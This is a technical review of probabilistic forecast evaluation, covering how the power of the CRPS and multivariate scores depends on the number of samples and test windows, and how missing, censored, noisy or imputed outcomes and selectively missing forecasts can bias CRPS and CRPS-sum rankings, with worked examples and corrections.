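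The ratio d/m matters because of sampling noise. If one forecast has the wrong mean for a single variable, the other d − 1 variables contribute nothing to the expected difference between the scores. But the two forecasts are sampled separately, so each of those variables adds noise with a variance proportional to 1/m. The total noise variance grows with d/m and eventually hides the error. The usual solar test has 3,288 variables, so with 400 samples the ratio is about 8.

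More windows can compensate for low power, but many are needed. A power of 20% at n = 30 means that √n · μ/σ is 0.80, and a power of 80% requires 2.49. That takes (2.49/0.80)², or nearly ten, times as many windows, in line with Marcotte and colleagues' figure of about 300. The standard electricity data set is too short for that many, with 5,790 hourly observations, or 241 days, of which the usual test uses seven.

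### The solar test

To see whether these results hold on realistic data, Marcotte and colleagues also used the solar experiment described at the start, treating their fitted model as the truth. Each forecast covered 137 plants over 12 hours in ten-minute steps, or 9,864 variables. They used 100 samples and 30 windows. Besides removing the correlations, they damaged the forecast in two other ways and measured the effect on the company's profit. Where the paper's main text and appendix give different statistical powers, the table lists both, main text first.

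| Damage to the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.30 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.05 |

The discrepancy matters for the multiplied forecast, since 0.85 would be a dependable test and 0.37 would not. The other two rows lead to the same conclusions in both versions. The marginal CRPS misses the lost correlations entirely, and the variogram score misses the added constant because it cancels in every difference between plants. The energy score also mostly misses the constant, although that error cost the company the most.

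The energy and variogram scores detected correlation errors much better on the solar data than in the simulations, even with 100 samples for 9,864 variables. Real solar correlations are strong, so removing them all is a bigger error than the carefully sized errors in the simulations. The result didn't carry over to other data. When all correlations were removed, the energy score's power was 0.35 on electricity data and 0.34 on air-pollution data, and the variogram score's was 0.71 and 0.30.

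Marcotte and colleagues warn that these real-data powers are too high, because they had to reuse the same 100 samples as outcomes and as forecasts, which leaves out part of the sampling noise. Their simulated results may not hold beyond the values of d and m they tried, especially since power did not always change smoothly with d. The method also treats windows as independent, but consecutive days share weather and habits, so n real windows contain less information than the formula assumes. Finally, it compares a wrong forecast with a perfect one, whereas in practice both forecasts are wrong.

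### What carries over to CRPS-sum

Marcotte and colleagues did not test CRPS-sum. Their finding about d/m mostly does not apply to it, because a day-ahead hourly forecast has only 24 totals to score, however many series there are, and 100 samples is more than that. Their finding about dependence partly applies. When 16 series all have the pairwise correlation from their benchmark, 0.21, and the forecaster treats them as independent, the same calculation gives CRPS-sum a power of 0.62 with 30 outcomes and unlimited samples. If the correlations alternate between +0.21 and −0.21, its power drops to 0.11.

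The need for many outcomes still applies in full. The next table uses the formula for Gaussian totals to show how many independent observed totals an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting each error, using the fair estimate.

| Error in the forecast of the total | Increase in average CRPS-sum | Outcomes needed, unlimited samples | Outcomes needed, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 series with correlation 0.1, treated as independent | 17% | 21 | 24 |
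| Spread of the total half what it should be | 8% | 49 | 66 |
| Spread of the total 10% too narrow | 0.3% | 1,500 | 23,000 |
| 100 series, +0.1 within halves and −0.1 between, treated as independent | 0.07% | 5,300 | 320,000 |

For the large errors, 100 samples are nearly as good as an unlimited number, but they are far too few for the small ones. With 100 samples per forecaster, the difference between two forecasters' scores on a single outcome has a random error of about 16% of the average score, which is far larger than a gap of 0.3%. With 10,000 samples, the comparison in the third row needs about 1,700 outcomes instead of 23,000.

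With seven independent outcomes, the power for the first row is about 0.4, so the test would miss a forecaster who ignores all dependence about 60% of the time. A seven-day solar test contains 168 hourly totals, but they are not independent, since a cloudy front that spoils the noon forecast usually spoils the one o'clock forecast too. The effective number of outcomes is between 7 and 168, depending on how strongly the score differences are correlated from hour to hour. The taxi test has 57 windows, which makes it better at detecting gross errors, but that is still far short of the number in the third row.

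### More data sets instead of more windows

Recent benchmarks have added evidence mainly by adding data sets. GiftEval has 23, and the benchmark for complete forecast paths by Yao and colleagues has 94 tasks. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 190 series from 19 fields, with related text such as news events. They found that model rankings were quite unstable with fewer than 20 series, the usual size of earlier benchmarks of this kind. They mainly measured the error of point forecasts, so the finding is not specific to the CRPS, but it points to the same shortage of independent evidence.

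Extra data sets help because their outcomes aren't all affected by the same week's weather. A model that scores best on most of 23 data sets is probably a good general choice, but a grid operator who needs the best model for one grid can only identify it with more outcomes from that grid.

For pretrained models, adding earlier test windows may also bring in periods that the model saw in training. Liu and colleagues split their search-trend data at June 2024, when the training data of two language models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, ended. Both models had errors about 13% larger after that date than before it, while the errors of two time series foundation models changed by less than 2%. Only windows after the end of a model's training data give a clean test, and a new model may have few of them.

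### Choosing m and n

Marcotte and colleagues recommend raising both the number of samples m and the number of test windows n well above current practice. To check whether m is large enough for a CRPS-sum comparison, one can draw a second independent set of samples from the same model and score it on the same windows. If the two scores differ by as much as the gap between the competing models, m is too small. Every model in a comparison should have the same number of samples and be scored with the same estimate of the CRPS. If the numbers of samples have to differ, every model should be scored with the fair estimate.

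For n, an evaluator can use the power formula on a pilot test. First take the difference between the two models' scores in each window, then the mean and standard deviation of those differences. The number of windows needed for 80% power is about

n = (2.49 × standard deviation / mean)²

If one model scores 2% better on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 10% across windows, a reliable comparison needs about 155 windows. Averaging the hourly scores within each window first avoids counting a day's 24 totals as 24 independent outcomes. If the mean and standard deviation come from a pilot with a handful of windows, the estimate is rough because both are uncertain.

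Marcotte and colleagues also suggest looking up a score's power in their published benchmark for the relevant d, m and n, and for the kind of error that would harm the user most. High power there does not guarantee high power on real data, but low power is a warning, since the score has already failed on a simple case. They advise adding other checks, such as testing whether outcomes fall inside the forecast's ranges as often as they should and plotting the forecast correlations. They also see promise in combining scores, since the CRPS and the variogram score tend to miss different errors.

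When the data has too few test windows for a reliable comparison, evaluators should report two models as tied if their scores differ by 1% or 2%.

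## What happens to a CRPS comparison when outcomes or forecasts are missing?

When some outcomes are missing, evaluators usually average the CRPS over the rest. This average estimates how well a model forecasts the recorded outcomes, which may differ from how well it forecasts all of them. The two are the same if values go missing purely by chance. If values go missing more often in some conditions, such as certain weather, a worse model can rank above a better one. If the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. Missing forecasts cause a similar problem, because forecasters may skip the hard cases.

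### Averaging over the recorded outcomes

Let mᵢ be 1 if outcome i is on record and 0 if it is missing. The usual average is

masked CRPS = Σᵢ mᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ) / Σᵢ mᵢ.

The R package described in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* automatically deletes every row that lacks a forecast or an outcome and prints a message with the number of rows deleted.

With many cases, the masked CRPS settles at the expected CRPS given that the outcome was recorded. The average over all cases is

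r × (average over recorded cases) + (1 − r) × (average over missing cases),

where r is the share of outcomes on record. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, point out that recorded data estimate the first average under almost any conditions, but that nobody can estimate the second from them without further assumptions. Even a few gaps can matter. If 10% of the outcomes are missing and those hours are twice as hard to forecast, the masked CRPS is 9% too low, and published models often differ by less than that.

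The same mask should apply to the scores and to the sum of absolute outcomes that the scaled CRPS divides by. If a file stores missing values as zeros and the code treats them as data, each one counts as an hour without output, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score for it. This error is easy to overlook in solar data, where half of the real values are also zero.

### Gaps that fall by chance

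If gaps fall completely at random, the masked CRPS is still right on average for every model, and the comparison only becomes noisier. The amount of added noise depends on how the gaps are arranged. Suppose the score differences between two models have a correlation of 0.5 between any two hours of the same day. Losing 12 scattered hours from every day raises the variance of the daily average by only 4%, because the remaining hours share the same weather. Losing every second day doubles the variance of the overall average. The gaps in the Southampton record were mostly six-day blocks, which add more noise than scattered hours.

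### Gaps that follow the weather

Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, and a sensor works on every calm day but fails on 90% of stormy ones. Two models forecast the plant's output, and both have an input that indicates a day ahead whether a storm is coming.

| Average CRPS | Calm days | Stormy days | All days | Recorded days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.27 |
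| Model B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.36 |

Stormy days make up half of all days but only one in eleven recorded days. As a result, A scores better on the recorded days even though B is better over the whole year. More data would not correct this, since the recorded days would keep the same mix.

A model that forecasts the true distribution cannot lose in this way. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under a proper score, forecasting the true distribution for each set of conditions gives the best average score, whatever the mix of conditions. The sensor failures change how many stormy days are in the test, but not the distribution of output on a stormy day. So if A had forecast the true distribution, its average score would have matched or beaten B's on both kinds of day.

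This guarantee holds only if the forecaster knows the conditions that cause the gaps. Suppose the plant produces 10 MWh on calm days and 2 MWh on stormy ones, and nobody can predict storms a day ahead. The honest forecast gives each value a probability of one half and scores 2.0 every day. A forecaster who knows about the sensor can give 10 MWh a probability of 10/11, its share of the recorded days. That forecast averages 0.66 on recorded days and 3.34 on all days.

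In Rubin's terms these gaps are still missing at random if a weather station records the wind every day. But the wind reading arrives after the forecast, so missing at random is not enough for comparing forecasts. The forecasters must also have had the information that explains the gaps before they made their forecasts.

### Gaps that depend on the outcome

When the chance of being recorded depends on the outcome itself, the recorded outcomes follow a different distribution from the true one. A proper score applied to them favours a forecast of that distribution, whose density is

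(probability that an outcome of y is recorded) × (true density at y), rescaled to total 1.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) credits this result to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). *Forecaster's Dilemma* states it for any proper score multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. A weight of 1 for recorded values and 0 for missing ones is a special case.

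Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be positive or negative, but only half of its positive values are recorded. Two thirds of the recorded values are then negative. At the threshold zero, an honest forecast of a 50% chance of a negative value gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the recorded values. A false forecast of 67% scores better, with an average of 0.222.

The same happens over the whole distribution. If the outcomes are standard normal, the correct forecast averages a CRPS of 0.564 on the recorded values. The false forecast that halves the density of positive values and rescales averages 0.538, which is about 5% better. On complete data it would average 0.590, about 5% worse than the correct forecast.

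Evaluators sometimes create such gaps themselves by looking only at cases where something extreme happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop owner who runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted it. Even an honest forecast will tend to look too low on such days. Forecasters who know that evaluators check only extreme cases have a reason to exaggerate the probability of extremes.

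Lerch and colleagues measured the effect by simulation. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the mean, the unconditional forecaster knows only that outcomes overall follow a standard normal distribution, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the correct mean.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 |
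|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.46** | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** |

The threshold of 1.64 keeps the top 5% of outcomes, and on those the forecaster with by far the worst overall score ranks first. When outcomes are more predictable, with the mean explaining most of their variation, the perfect forecaster ranks first on the extreme outcomes too.

If the interest is in extremes and the data are complete, the solution is to weight thresholds instead of outcomes, as Matheson and Winkler already allowed. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed, is

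∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

and it remains proper because w depends on the threshold z and not on what happened. With w equal to 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, the three forecasters score 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575, so the perfect one is first again. But this score needs every outcome, including the ordinary ones, since a forecaster who announces an extreme that does not come must pay for it. It replaces a bad way of selecting data and does nothing for data that are already lost.

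### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

Inverse-probability weighting tries to undo the selection. Each recorded case gets a weight of one over its probability of being recorded, πᵢ, so that it also stands in for similar cases that went missing:

weighted CRPS = (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ) / πᵢ,

where n counts all cases, recorded or not. The method works because a case with probability πᵢ enters the sum with weight 1/πᵢ a fraction πᵢ of the time, so on average it counts exactly once.

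Over 100 calm and 100 stormy days, the sensor typically records all 100 calm days, which get a weight of 1, and 10 stormy days, which get a weight of 10. Model A's weighted score is (100 × 1.0 + 10 × 10 × 4.0)/200 = 2.5 and model B's is 2.1, the same as their scores on complete data. In the second example, each recorded positive value gets a weight of 2. The correct 50% forecast still scores 0.25, while the incorrect 67% forecast now scores 0.278.

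That second case shows that weighting can correct even for gaps that depend on the outcome, if the probability that each outcome is observed is known. For example, a network operator who deliberately transmits only every second positive reading would know these probabilities.

### What the weights cost

The weighted average depends heavily on a few cases. In the sensor example, 10 stormy days carry half of the total weight, and the 110 recorded days give an average about as precise as 36 equally weighted days would. If the sensor failed on 99% of stormy days, the test would contain one recorded stormy day on average, with a weight of 100, and there would be a 37% chance that it contained none.

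Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n often makes the estimate steadier. If the sensor records only 5 stormy days, Model A's score is 1.5 with the plain formula and 2.0 with the normalised one, while the true value is 2.5. Here the evaluator can more simply average each model's scores separately for calm and stormy days and then weight the two averages equally, which gives 2.5 for Model A however many stormy days the sensor records. Publishing both averages also lets readers reweight them for the mix of weather at their own site.

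Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is never recorded. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves the general result for forecasts that influence which action people take, when only the chosen action's outcome is observed. The weighted score is proper if every action has a positive probability of being chosen, and the paper gives a counterexample where some actions have zero probability.

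### When nobody knows the probabilities

The evaluator usually has to estimate the probabilities from the data, and the ranking depends on getting them about right. If the evaluator estimated that the sensor failed on 50% of stormy days instead of 90%, each recorded stormy day would get a weight of 2, and models A and B would tie at 1.5. With any smaller weight, A would win.

Kang and Schafer tested how well such estimates work when the model for the probabilities is slightly wrong. In their simulation, half the values were missing, and the average was 210 over all cases but 200 over the recorded ones. A standard logistic regression on distorted versions of the four variables that caused the gaps seemed to fit well, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. Yet the weighted estimates were biased and very imprecise, because small errors in probabilities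 close to zero become large errors in the weights.

"Doubly robust" methods combine a model of which values are missing with a model of the values themselves, and are correct in large samples if either model is correct. When both models were slightly wrong, none of the doubly robust methods Kang and Schafer tried did better than predicting the missing values by regression. In a forecast comparison, regression would mean predicting each forecasting model's missing scores from the weather and averaging over all days. The simplest version uses the averages for calm and stormy days as the predictions.

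Both approaches assume that the recorded variables explain the gaps. Kang and Schafer call this assumption unrealistic in many applications, and an evaluator cannot confirm it from the recorded data because the values needed to test it are missing. For the meter that fails when output is high, the evaluator would need the probability of a gap at each level of output, but output was not recorded during the gaps.

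Gaps in the training data raise the same problem. *ICYM2I* (2025), a paper on models that combine several kinds of input, argues that training a model on recorded cases and testing it on other recorded cases distorts both its fit and its test score. The paper corrects both with inverse-probability weights.

### Outcomes known only to exceed a limit

When a meter that can measure at most 10 MWh overloads, we still know that the output was above 10 MWh. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. Waiting times can be right-censored too. If an engineer stops watching a machine after four months and it still works, we know only that its lifetime is longer than four months.

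Suppose a plant produces 6 or 14 MWh with equal probability, and its meter can't read above 10 MWh. The table gives the average scores under four ways of treating the overloaded readings.

| Treatment of readings above 10 | Honest forecast: 6 or 14 | False forecast: 6 or 10 | False forecast: always 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| Enter them as 10 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| Full CRPS for exact readings, CRPS up to 10 for the others | 1.5 | **1** | 2 |
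| CRPS up to 10 for all readings | **1** | **1** | 2 |

Only the last method is proper. It integrates the squared gap between the two curves over thresholds up to the limit. For each of those thresholds, the evaluator knows whether the outcome was above or below it, even when the meter overloaded. With samples, this is the same as replacing every sample and every outcome above 10 with 10 and computing the ordinary CRPS. The honest forecast ties with "6 or 10" because the data contain no information about how the output is distributed above the limit.

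The third method, published as the "survival-CRPS", still favours early or low forecasts. A forecaster who expects values above the limit is penalised for that part of the distribution when the outcome is low, but is not rewarded for it when the outcome is high.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) compared these treatments on 10,000 simulated product lifetimes. One forecaster used the available information as well as possible, and another had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early.

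| Score | Ideal forecaster | Pessimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all lifetimes known | **0.495** | 0.576 |
| CRPS, only failures within 4 months | 0.315 | **0.237** |
| Survival-CRPS, limit 2 months | 0.007 | **0.005** |
| CRPS up to 6 months | **0.232** | 0.275 |
| CRPS up to 12 months | **0.479** | 0.558 |

About 21% of the products failed within four months, so the second row leaves out about four fifths of the cases. Dropping the products that survived favors a forecaster who expects everything to fail early.

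The choice of limit still matters for imperfect forecasters. With a limit of 6 months, a forecaster who predicted failures too late beat a less informed but honest one (0.380 against 0.440), but with a limit of 12 months the same forecaster lost (0.943 against 0.920). Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score computed from limited outcomes can reliably reward an honest forecast of the mean, because the mean depends on values beyond the limit. Quantile forecasts do not have this problem.

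### Limits that vary from case to case

If the limit is known for every case, the evaluator can use each case's own limit. In many studies, though, the limit is known only for the censored cases. For example, when a patient recovers in month 2, nobody finds out when that patient would otherwise have left the study.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, average over the limits that could have applied. Let G(s) be the probability that a case remains under observation beyond time s. For an event observed at time y, the score is

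∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^∞ [G(s)/G(y)] (1 − F(s))² ds,

and for a case that leaves at time y without an event, only the first integral remains.

The ratio G(s)/G(y) is a form of inverse-probability weighting. Suppose 80% of cases are still under observation at 2 months and 50% at 5 months. At the 5-month threshold, the evaluator can use only the half of survivors who are still under observation, but 80% of events at 2 months were recorded. Those events would be over-represented by a factor of 0.8/0.5, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Each threshold then counts in proportion to the share of cases still under observation there. Thresholds beyond the end of the study get zero weight, so a two-year study cannot test a forecast of five-year survival.

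The weights must not depend on the forecast being scored. An earlier proposal by Yanagisawa (2023) computes its weights from the true distribution of event times, which an evaluator may in practice replace with each forecast in turn. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, a ranked probability score weighted this way placed the true forecast second of five in two of four settings and last in another, where the competing forecasts were designed to exploit the weights. When the weights were based only on the censoring, the true forecast came first every time.

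Jonkers and colleagues assume that the time of leaving is independent of the time of the event, given each case's known characteristics. They recommend estimating G on separate data and using the same estimate for every forecaster. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) warn that the usual estimate of G, the Kaplan–Meier curve, assumes that leaving is unrelated to those characteristics. If the characteristics determine exactly when a case leaves, some cases have no chance of being observed at later times, and the weighted score is no longer valid. For data where every case's observation limit is known, Kvamme and Borgan propose a Brier score that uses the limits directly and needs no weights.

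### Noisy outcomes

A recorded outcome may also be wrong. If the readings contain random error, they are more spread out than the true values, and a proper score favours a forecast that matches the distribution of the readings over one that matches the distribution of the true values.

Suppose the true output, measured from its mean, is standard normal and the meter adds an independent standard normal error. When scored on the readings, the correct forecast, with a standard deviation of 1, has an average CRPS of 0.818, while a forecast with a standard deviation of 1.41 has a better score of 0.798. When scored on the true values, the correct forecast would be better, with 0.564 against 0.584. If the meter error is half as large as the natural variation, the correct forecast scores only 0.3% worse than one matched to the readings, so the problem is serious mainly when the meters are inaccurate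 or the competing models have very similar scores.

Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, compare two corrections for measurement error. The first, from Ferro (2017), adjusts the score so that its average over the possible readings of a given true value equals the score for that true value. For the log score of a Gaussian forecast, this means subtracting the variance of the measurement error from the squared difference between the reading and the forecast mean. The second, which they propose, averages the ordinary score over the true values that could have produced the reading.

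In the example, a reading of 2 is most likely an overestimate. Given this reading, the true value has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Averaging the CRPS over this distribution gives the honest forecast a score of 0.72, compared with 1.45 against the raw reading. Both corrections have the same average as a score against the truth, and the second never has a larger variance than the first.

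Both require the size and shape of the errors. The second also requires the distribution of the true values, which is what the forecasters are trying to predict. An evaluator who substitutes a rough historical distribution will favour forecasts that resemble it.

### Filled-in outcomes

Some evaluators fill the gaps with estimates and then score the forecasts as if nothing were missing. The score then favours forecasts that predict the estimates as well as the real outcomes. Suppose a plant produces 0 or 2 MWh with equal probability and the evaluator replaces each missing value with the mean, 1. If 10% of the outcomes are filled in, the forecast with the best average score gives 10% of its probability to an output of 1, which never occurs. If 60% are filled in, always forecasting exactly 1 gives an average CRPS of 0.4, which is better than the 0.5 for the correct forecast of 0 or 2 with equal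 probability.

Filling gaps with random draws avoids this if the draws come from the right distribution given all the observed data. In practice they come from a model, and any forecaster that uses a similar model has an advantage on those cases. A similar problem arises in weather forecasting, where predictions are often checked against reanalyses, which are gridded reconstructions of past weather. Naveau and Bessac list the model errors in these products among the reasons verification data are imperfect. It is safer to leave out the filled-in values when scoring, or at least to report how the ranking changes without them.

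### Missing forecasts and the common subset

When forecasts are missing, the outcomes are still available, so the evaluator can compare models on the cases that all of them attempted. In the earlier example of two solar forecasters, A and B, the weaker one, B, ranked first by submitting nothing on cloudy days. On the clear days that both attempted, A wins with a score of 2 to B's 3.

The common subset shrinks quickly as models join. If ten models each skip a random 20% of the cases, only about 11% of cases have all ten forecasts. One unreliable participant can remove most of the test for everyone else. Organisers therefore often set a minimum participation rate, but a forecaster can still skip the hardest cases up to the limit.

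Comparing raw average scores is most misleading when the targets differ in size. The example data in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, include one model that forecast only deaths and three that forecast both cases and deaths. One week in Germany had 106,987 cases, while one week in Italy had 78 deaths. The deaths-only model would look far better in a raw average even if it were no better at forecasting deaths.

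### Pairwise comparison

The scoringutils package follows the US hub's practice of comparing models two at a time. For each pair, it divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the cases both models forecast. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, and values below 1 are better than typical. Organisers can divide every model's relative skill by that of a baseline model.

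Now suppose half the days are clear and half are cloudy. Models A and B forecast on every day, and a third model, C, forecasts only on clear days.

| Model | Clear days | Cloudy days | Raw average | Ratios to the other two models | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.80 (B), 0.80 (C) | **0.80** |
| B | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 1.25 (A), 1.20 (C) | 1.22 |
| C | 2.5 | none | **2.5** | 1.25 (A), 0.83 (B) | 1.02 |

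C has the best raw average, but the method compares it with A and B only on clear days, when it scores worse than A and better than B. Its relative skill is therefore between theirs. The method still uses the cloudy days to compare A with B, whereas scoring only the common subset discards them.

The package's documentation advises including only models that attempted at least half of the targets. Two models that each cover more than half must share some cases, so the ratio of their scores can be computed. The documentation also recommends checking which forecasts are missing before scoring, because the gaps may be related to performance.

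### How selective participation still distorts the ranking

Pairwise comparison assumes that a model's results on the cases it attempted indicate how it would have done on the rest. Suppose C scores 1.5 on clear days and skips the cloudy ones, where it would have scored 20. Its relative skill is 0.61, much better than A's 1.03, but over all days it would have averaged 10.75 and come last. The 50% rule doesn't exclude C, because C attempted half of the days.

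A selective model can also change the order of two models that never missed a day:

| Model | Clear days | Cloudy days | Average over all days | Relative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | **5.5** | 1.05 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 | **0.93** |
| C | 2.5 | none | unknown | 1.02 |

A beats B over the same complete set of days, yet B has the better relative skill because the ratios to C count clear days a second time, and B is stronger on those. The right measure for comparing A with B is their direct ratio, 0.92 in A's favour, rather than the overall skill scores.

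Forecasters rarely miss rounds at random. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since it began, over half of them irregularly. Those who took part more often had smaller errors, and turnover was greatest in times of economic stress. A forecaster's average score therefore depends on both their skill and which quarters they answered, and the two effects are hard to separate.

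An organiser can remove much of the incentive to skip by announcing in advance that the baseline's forecast will replace any missing one. If B is the baseline in the first example, the version of C that scores 1.5 on clear days gets B's 12 on cloudy ones, so it averages 6.75 and ranks behind A, which averages 6. Skipping a day then counts as submitting the baseline forecast, so under a proper score a forecaster with better information does best by submitting a forecast based on it. The rule needs a baseline that covers every target, and it scores a team that joined late as if the team had submitted the baseline forecast in all the earlier weeks.

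## What happens to CRPS-sum when some series are missing?

If one of 137 solar plants has no reading at noon, the network's total at noon has no observed value. The marginal CRPS loses one score out of 137, but CRPS-sum loses the whole hour unless the evaluator redefines the total. Evaluators can drop the incomplete time steps, sum only the observed series, or fill the gaps with zeros or estimates. With many series, dropping steps can discard nearly all the data, and filling gaps with zeros can give a perfect forecaster a very bad score. Summing only the observed series is usually the best choice, but the total then covers different series at different time steps.

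Evaluators can avoid this problem when the total is measured separately. For example, a network operator may have a meter at the point where all its plants feed the grid, and can score the forecast total against that reading even when data from some plants are missing. The rest of this section covers data without a separate measurement of the total.

### Dropping incomplete time steps

Suppose every value has a 1% chance of being missing, independently of all the others. A time step with N series is then complete with probability 0.99^N. At that rate, the usual benchmark tests would keep the following:

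| Data set | Series | Complete time steps | Totals left in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 92% | 138 of 150 |
| Solar output | 137 | 25% | 42 of 168 |
| Electricity use | 370 | 2.4% | 4 of 168 |
| Road traffic | 963 | 0.006% | 0 of 168 |

The share of hours lost also depends on whether the series have gaps at the same times. If one central logger serves all 137 plants and fails 1% of the time, all the plants are missing in the same hours, and the test loses only 1% of its hours. If instead a single plant is offline for the whole seven-day solar test, only 0.7% of the values are missing, but no hour is complete.

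Dropping incomplete steps also magnifies the effect of any link between gaps and weather. Suppose calm and stormy hours are equally common, and each of the 137 plants fails to report in 0.5% of calm hours and 2% of stormy ones. Stormy hours supply 49.6% of the individual readings, so the marginal CRPS hardly changes. But all 137 plants report in about 50% of calm hours and only 6% of stormy ones, so stormy hours supply only 11% of the totals. Poor storm forecasts would therefore have little effect on a model's CRPS-sum. Inverse-probability weighting could restore the balance, with a weight of about 2 for each complete calm hour and 16 for each complete stormy one, though such weighting usually makes the estimate less precise.

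As with the marginal CRPS, the divisor needs the same mask as the numerator. If the evaluator scores the 42 complete solar hours but divides by the absolute outcomes of all 168, CRPS-sum is about a quarter of its proper value.

An evaluator can keep more of the data by scoring the totals of smaller groups. With the 370 electricity customers split into 37 fixed groups of ten, each group is complete 90% of the time at the same 1% missing rate. The CRPS of the group totals still responds to dependence within each group, but not between groups.

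### Adding up only the series on record

With mᵢₜ equal to 1 if series i has a recorded value at time t and 0 if not, the evaluator can score

CRPS( distribution of Σᵢ mᵢₜ Xᵢₜ , Σᵢ mᵢₜ yᵢₜ ).

When some series are missing, CRPS-sum can be computed by deleting them from every forecast sample, adding up the remaining series within each sample, and comparing these sums with the sum of the recorded outcomes.

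The score is proper if the pattern of missing values is independent of the outcomes, given what the forecasters knew. For any fixed pattern, the true joint distribution gives the true distribution of the sum of the observed series, so no forecast can score better on average. The same is then true when averaging over patterns.

The condition matters because without it, a wrong forecast can score better than the true one. Suppose two plants have the same weather, so that both produce 0 MWh or both produce 2 MWh, with equal probability, and plant B's meter fails whenever B produces 2. When both plants are recorded, their total is always 0. When only A is recorded, its output is always 2. The true forecast has an average score of 0.75 MWh on these partial totals. An absurd forecast that A will certainly produce 2 and B will certainly produce −2 gets a perfect score of 0 every time.

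Even with harmless gaps, the scored sum covers different series at different steps, so the weight of each step in the average also changes. Suppose a network has one large plant with a forecast standard deviation of 50 MWh and nine small ones with 5 MWh each, all independent and Gaussian. A perfect forecaster's average CRPS-sum is 29.5 MWh when all ten plants are recorded and 8.5 MWh when the large one is missing. The average over the test therefore depends mostly on the hours when the large plant's meter worked.

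The penalty for ignoring dependence also shrinks as series drop out. The table is for 100 Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair and a forecaster who treats them as independent.

| Series on record | Increase in average CRPS-sum |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 25 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0 |

When only one series is observed, CRPS-sum equals that series' CRPS. When there are many gaps, CRPS-sum therefore tests partly the dependence between series and partly their marginal forecasts, in proportions that depend on which values are missing.

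Missing series can also help an evaluation, because a partial total sometimes exposes an error that the full total hides. In the earlier example of 100 series whose positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, a forecaster who assumes independence loses almost nothing on the full total. If an outage removes one of the two halves, the same forecaster loses 12% on the total of the other half. Koochali and colleagues' averaged exchange-rate forecast would also score worse on a partial total, because its errors cancel only when every currency is included. An evaluator with complete data could look for such errors by hiding random series and scoring the partial totals alongside the full one.

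Dividing both the forecast and the observed partial total by the number of observed series makes the time steps more comparable. In the 100-series example, if each series has a standard deviation of 1, losing half of them lowers the standard deviation of the total from 33 to 17, but raises that of the average only from 0.33 to 0.34. The score stays proper under the same condition as before, because the divisor depends on the mask and not on the outcomes. However, each small series gets more weight when fewer series are present.

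### Lower scores from smaller totals

Li, Leung and Wu (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning of Multivariate Time Series with Temporal Irregularity*, included only the observed variables in CRPS-sum for asynchronous data, which they define as data where at least one variable is missing at some of the observation times. They scored their forecaster, the Recurrent Flow Network (RFN), with 100 samples from its forecast distribution.

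One of their experiments shows how much this convention alone can change the score. They simulated five correlated variables and made two incomplete versions. In the synchronous version they kept a random half of the time points, with all five variables present. In the asynchronous version they deleted a random half of each variable's values separately. These are two of the eight models they tested:

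| Model | CRPS, synchronous | CRPS, asynchronous | CRPS-sum, synchronous | CRPS-sum, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | 0.192 | 0.222 | 0.637 | 0.442 |
| RFN with GRU-D | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.582 | 0.341 |

All eight models forecast single variables slightly worse on the asynchronous data, with a marginal CRPS 1% to 16% higher, but their CRPS-sum was 30% to 41% lower. Smaller totals can account for the drop, because an asynchronous time point with at least one observation has 2.6 variables on average instead of 5. For equally variable series, this alone would lower a perfect forecaster's CRPS-sum by 30% if the series were independent and by 48% if they were perfectly correlated. A reader who compared only CRPS-sum might conclude that the asynchronous data were easier to forecast.

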